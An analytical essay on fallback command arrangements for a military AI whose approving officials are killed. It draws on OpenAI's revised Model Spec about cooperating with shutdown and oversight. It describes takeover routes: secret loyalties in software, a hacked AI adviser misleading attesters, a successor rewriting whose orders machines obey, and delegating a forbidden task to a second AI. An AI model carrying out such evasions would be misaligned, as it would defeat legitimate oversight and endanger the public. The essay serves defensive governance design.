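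OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The fullest description of the change is in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese news article that compares the new version with the one from August. A new principle requires OpenAI's GPT models to cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or shut them down, and to obey orders to pause or stop. The models must treat their own judgement as fallible even when confident, and may not put it above legitimate decisions by those responsible for governing them. The principle sits at the highest of five levels, which no instruction in a conversation can override. The August version already told models not to make escaping shutdown a goal, but had no separate section on cooperating with oversight.

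*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT should also report any evidence that somebody has compromised its oversight. That works if somebody is left to receive the report. 日本時事新聞 describes no rule for when the authorised people are dead, and the principle depends on those people existing and on the model being able to recognise them.

OpenAI does not want its models to fill such a gap by deciding for themselves who should rule. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company wants them to follow a chain of command instead of pursuing humanity's benefit on their own judgement. Yet OpenAI's announcement of the October revision, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, calls for models to use good judgement "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". A decapitation with no written fallback would be such a situation. The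 safest way to avoid the conflict is to rank the possible claimants before an attack, so the model does not have to choose among them.

Under another addition to the Spec, GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when somebody describes the task as a simulation or a test. This would make it harder to pass off an attack as a drill, as the Valkyrie plotters did with their first false alarm. Mowshowitz quotes an exception for when the model has explicit instructions otherwise. A conspirator with the authority to declare an exercise might use that exception. Mowshowitz also asks why the rule covers only side effects and not all effects. The Spec also bars GPT from evading a prohibition by handing the task to another system. Without this rule, a fallback holder who could not order one AI to alter the approval rules might get a second one to do it.

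These documents may not govern a military system. Anthropic's constitution applies to its general-access models and allows for specialised models that do not fully fit it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect its Model Spec, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

Both companies also give themselves the highest authority over their models. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which its customers give instructions. An article in Lawfare criticises Anthropic for keeping ultimate authority over Claude while presenting its rules as a constitution. If a government bought a military AI on similar terms and then lost its approvers, the supplier's staff could become an unplanned fallback, because they could still retrain the model or switch it off. A government would need to decide before an attack whether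 it wanted the supplier to have that role.

### Five of the seven are dead

In this example, the seven officials control a military AI that runs drones, missile defences and the robots that guard army bases. The AI acts on an order only when at least four of them approve. A missile kills five of the officials, leaving two with working keys. The number of officials and the fallbacks below are illustrations. The idea of shared approval comes from Forethought's proposal, and the fallbacks adapt arrangements governments and engineers already use for other purposes.

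| Fallback | What still works | People needed for misuse before an attack | People needed after a real attack | How normal command returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Only forces that people run | 4 | Nobody can give an order until new members take office | New members fill the empty seats |
| Listed defensive tasks | Tasks approved in advance | 4, or perhaps 1 hacker for the listed tasks | Perhaps 1 hacker for the listed tasks; nobody can order anything else | New members fill the seats; the list runs throughout |
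| One successor who judges the trigger | Everything | 1 | 1 | She steps down, or her authority expires |
| One successor and three attesters | Everything | 4 | 1 | She steps down, or her authority expires |
| Reserve quorum of four out of seven | Everything, after a handover | 4 | 4 | Attesters transfer authority back to the refilled first group |

The counts assume that the machines obey any properly approved order, that the people are independent and that nobody has tampered with the software. If a supplier had built a secret loyalty into the software, every number in the table could fall to one.

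Ordinary server software freezes by default when it loses its majority. The designers of a military system would also have to define what freezing means. Drones in the air cannot simply switch off, so they might land at the nearest base and lock their weapons. Missile defences would stop too, perhaps while more missiles were on the way. Freezing would keep the two survivors from misusing the force, but also from protecting anyone with it.

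A freeze also moves the power to misuse the system to whoever can fill the empty seats. If the head of state alone could appoint five new members, one person would have chosen more than the four needed for a majority. Dividing the appointments among institutions would prevent this. The executive might choose three of the seven members, the legislature two and the courts two. No institution could then reach four through its own appointees, however many members an attack had killed. Each seat could also have a named successor in another city, so that a new quorum could form in hours instead of weeks.

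Letting the AI continue only listed defensive tasks would leave less of the country exposed. The officials would approve the list in peacetime. It could include shooting down missiles headed for the country's cities, repairing military communications and moving equipment out of danger. Eisenhower's instructions drew a similar distinction between bombers in the air and targets on the ground.

The list should apply at all times, before an attack as well as after it. Nobody would then gain anything by pretending that the officials were dead, because their deaths would not give the machine any new powers. The remaining danger is that somebody feeds the machine false data about its target. A hacker who made an airliner look like a missile could cause a disaster whether or not the quorum was alive. On 11 September 2001, people who had every reason to be careful mistook a medical helicopter for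 a hijacked airliner.

It would be safer to list the particular actions an AI may take, and where, than to authorise defence in general. In 1958 James Lay noticed that a clause about defence would have let commanders fire nuclear weapons into Soviet-bloc territory. Similarly, an AI permitted to "stop the source of an attack" might bomb a foreign launch site or disperse a crowd outside a barracks.

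A single successor keeps the whole force usable. She could fight, retreat or accept a ceasefire, and there would be no doubt about who was in command. This is the fastest option, but after a real attack she could misuse the force on her own, even if attesters had to confirm the trigger. Unlike a human army, an obedient AI force would contain no one able to refuse her.

Recalling the delegated authority would also depend largely on the successor. Iran's forces wound down their fire within about two days of a ceasefire order from their recognised leader, but a successor who did not want to give up command might never issue such an order. A new quorum would then have to authenticate its own order to the machines and show that hers was out of date.

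The reserve quorum resembles devolution, except that it still requires four approvers. Another seven people would live and work far from the capital, and any four of them could command the force once the first group had lost its majority. The government would have to pay and train seven more trusted officials, who must practise often enough to know one another's voices and procedures.

Adding a second group gives a conspirator more people to approach. Suppose each official has an independent 10 per cent chance of being willing to join a plot. The chance that a group of seven contains at least four willing members is about 0.27 per cent. With two such groups, each able to take command without outside confirmation, the chance that at least one contains four or more rises to about 0.54 per cent. The increase is much smaller if the reserve group also needs confirmation from attesters.

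A cut cable could also leave the first group, still alive, and its reserve both commanding the same army. One solution is to have each group's authority expire after a short term unless three of five attesters sign to renew it. They may sign for the reserve only after the first group's last term has run out. Any two sets of three attesters share at least one member, so both groups could hold a current term only if an attester cheated or a machine's clock was wrong. As on Lamport's fictional island of Paxos, the reserve would wait a little longer than the likely error in the clocks.

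The attesters would gain the power to end a living quorum's command, because three of them could refuse to renew its term. The army would then fall back on its defensive list, which makes the refusal less useful to a plotter and less dangerous to everyone else.

### Limits on the fallback holder

Attesters are useful only if they learn about an attack in different ways. Forethought imagines plotters hacking an AI adviser that most of an army relies on, and using it to persuade every officer at once that a coup is bound to succeed. A hacked adviser could also persuade five attesters that the officials were dead, so five people relying on one AI system's assessment are little better than one attester. It would be better if one could call the officials directly, another could see the site and a third received reports from an organisation outside the army. None of them should be in line for a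 seat on the reserve quorum.

The attesters should be asked whether at least four of the seven officials can still respond, and the fallback should open only if the answer is no. If one living official were enough to keep it closed, either of the two survivors could block it, although two people cannot command the force. Opening it whenever any official was missing would be far too loose. To trigger the fallback falsely without corrupting the attesters, a plotter would have to silence at least four officials.

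A delay gives surviving officials time to come forward. Waits of several days, like those in the House of Representatives' quorum rule and the Liquid network, would be too long for missile defence, but with a defensive list, the rest of the force need not be ready at once. The reserve quorum might take over logistics after an hour and receive permission to attack another country only after a day. If the attack were real, though, a lone successor could abuse her position just as easily once the delay ended. The delay would also give an enemy a day in which the army could not strike back.

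Machines could enforce an expiry date better than people do. Each copy could stop accepting the fallback holder's orders after 72 hours, even if it had lost all contact and could not receive a recall. Somebody other than the holder would have to approve any extension, since otherwise the holder could extend the term indefinitely. If the time ran out before a new quorum formed, the force would again be limited to the defensive list. A government could plan for that gap, but it would find expiry harder to accept if it left the country with no defences.

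Narrow powers are the main protection after a real attack, when the attesters can no longer help. They don't increase the number of people needed to give an order, but they limit what one person can order. The successor might be allowed to defend the borders but not to send machines into cities, surround a parliament or arrest officials. Forethought's point about battalions suggests also limiting how many machines the successor controls. A tenth of the army's machines might still be enough for a coup if the other nine tenths were frozen.

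Stopping the AI systems could require fewer officials than starting them. The two surviving officials cannot approve an attack, but either might have the right to order a pause. This arrangement would fit OpenAI's principle of accepting authorised orders to stop. It would let one survivor restrain a reserve quorum that had taken over by mistake, but it would also let one traitor halt an attack the country needed. A single official should therefore not be able to stop actions on the defensive list.

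A ban on changing whose orders the machines follow or the approval rules is the most important of these limits, because it protects all the others. Without it, a successor with 72 hours of authority could install software that accepted only her orders, and the army would keep obeying her after her term expired. Similarly, under the House rule, a provisional quorum cannot expel absent opponents. For a military AI, the ban would have to cover retraining, software updates, the list of valid keys and the clocks that end the fallback.

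However, the ban obstructs recall, because a refilled quorum needs new keys for its five new members, and adding keys changes the approval system. The institutions that appoint the members could separately hold the power to add keys, which the fallback holder could neither use nor block. A wartime security flaw is harder to deal with, because forbidding every update may let an enemy who is exploiting the flaw take control of the force. One compromise would let the fallback holder switch off a damaged part and leave its repair until the quorum returns.

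Forethought wants AI systems to refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties, which would support the ban. Refusal alone is a weak defence if the holder controls the AI that refuses, so the computers that accept updates would also need protections that she could not remove. The ban also cannot correct a loyalty inserted years earlier, so auditors would have to look for one before the army used the system.

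### One holder or none

Those who would accept a single holder can argue that a freeze gives an enemy a reason to strike first. The country might then be conquered by an enemy that has no quorum at all. A reserve group can fail in the same attack, and a group scattered by bombing may not find four members in time. One lawful successor can act in minutes. She can also end the war, which an AI that is frozen or limited to a list of defensive actions cannot do. The United States already accepts a single decision-maker for its nuclear weapons.

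If an army freezes because its quorum was destroyed, the country can restart it once it has a new quorum, but it may have no way to undo a takeover. Forethought argues that a leader with a loyal AI workforce could replace even the supporters who helped him win, and might stay in power indefinitely. Past dictators needed their supporters, and all of them eventually died or lost power.

The choice between a freeze and a single successor also affects who gains from killing the five officials. Under a freeze, an enemy state gains but nobody inside the government does, provided that no one person can refill the seats. With a single successor, the enemy gains less, but the successor gains control of an army. Insiders know the officials' movements and can cut a cable more easily than a foreign government can fire a missile at the capital, so a fallback that rewards an insider may encourage an attack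 on the officials.

A rough calculation shows where the disagreement lies. Let a be the chance of a decapitation in which the country badly needs the frozen part of its AI force, and L the harm of not having it. Let b be the chance that somebody abuses the single-holder fallback to take power, and D the harm of that takeover. A single holder is the better choice when

**aL > bD**

If a takeover would be ten times as harmful as losing the use of the force, decapitation has to be more than ten times as likely as abuse for a fallback to be worthwhile. Nobody can measure these chances with any confidence, and they depend on the design. A well-known successor makes a foreign strike less attractive but an inside plot more attractive. A good defensive list reduces the harm of losing the use of the force, and tight limits on the successor reduce both the chance of abuse and the harm a takeover would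 do.

A reserve quorum keeps most of the force usable without giving it to one person, so a government less often has to choose between a single holder and paralysis. It faces that choice again if the attack destroys the reserve as well. A single holder with a short term then seems an acceptable risk for machines that can only intercept missiles or guard a border, but paralysis looks safer for machines that can occupy the holder's own capital, with the defensive list still running and other institutions free to appoint a new quorum. A government could reasonably choose a single holder even for those machines if it was certain of imminent invasion and confident that it could make its successor's term expire.
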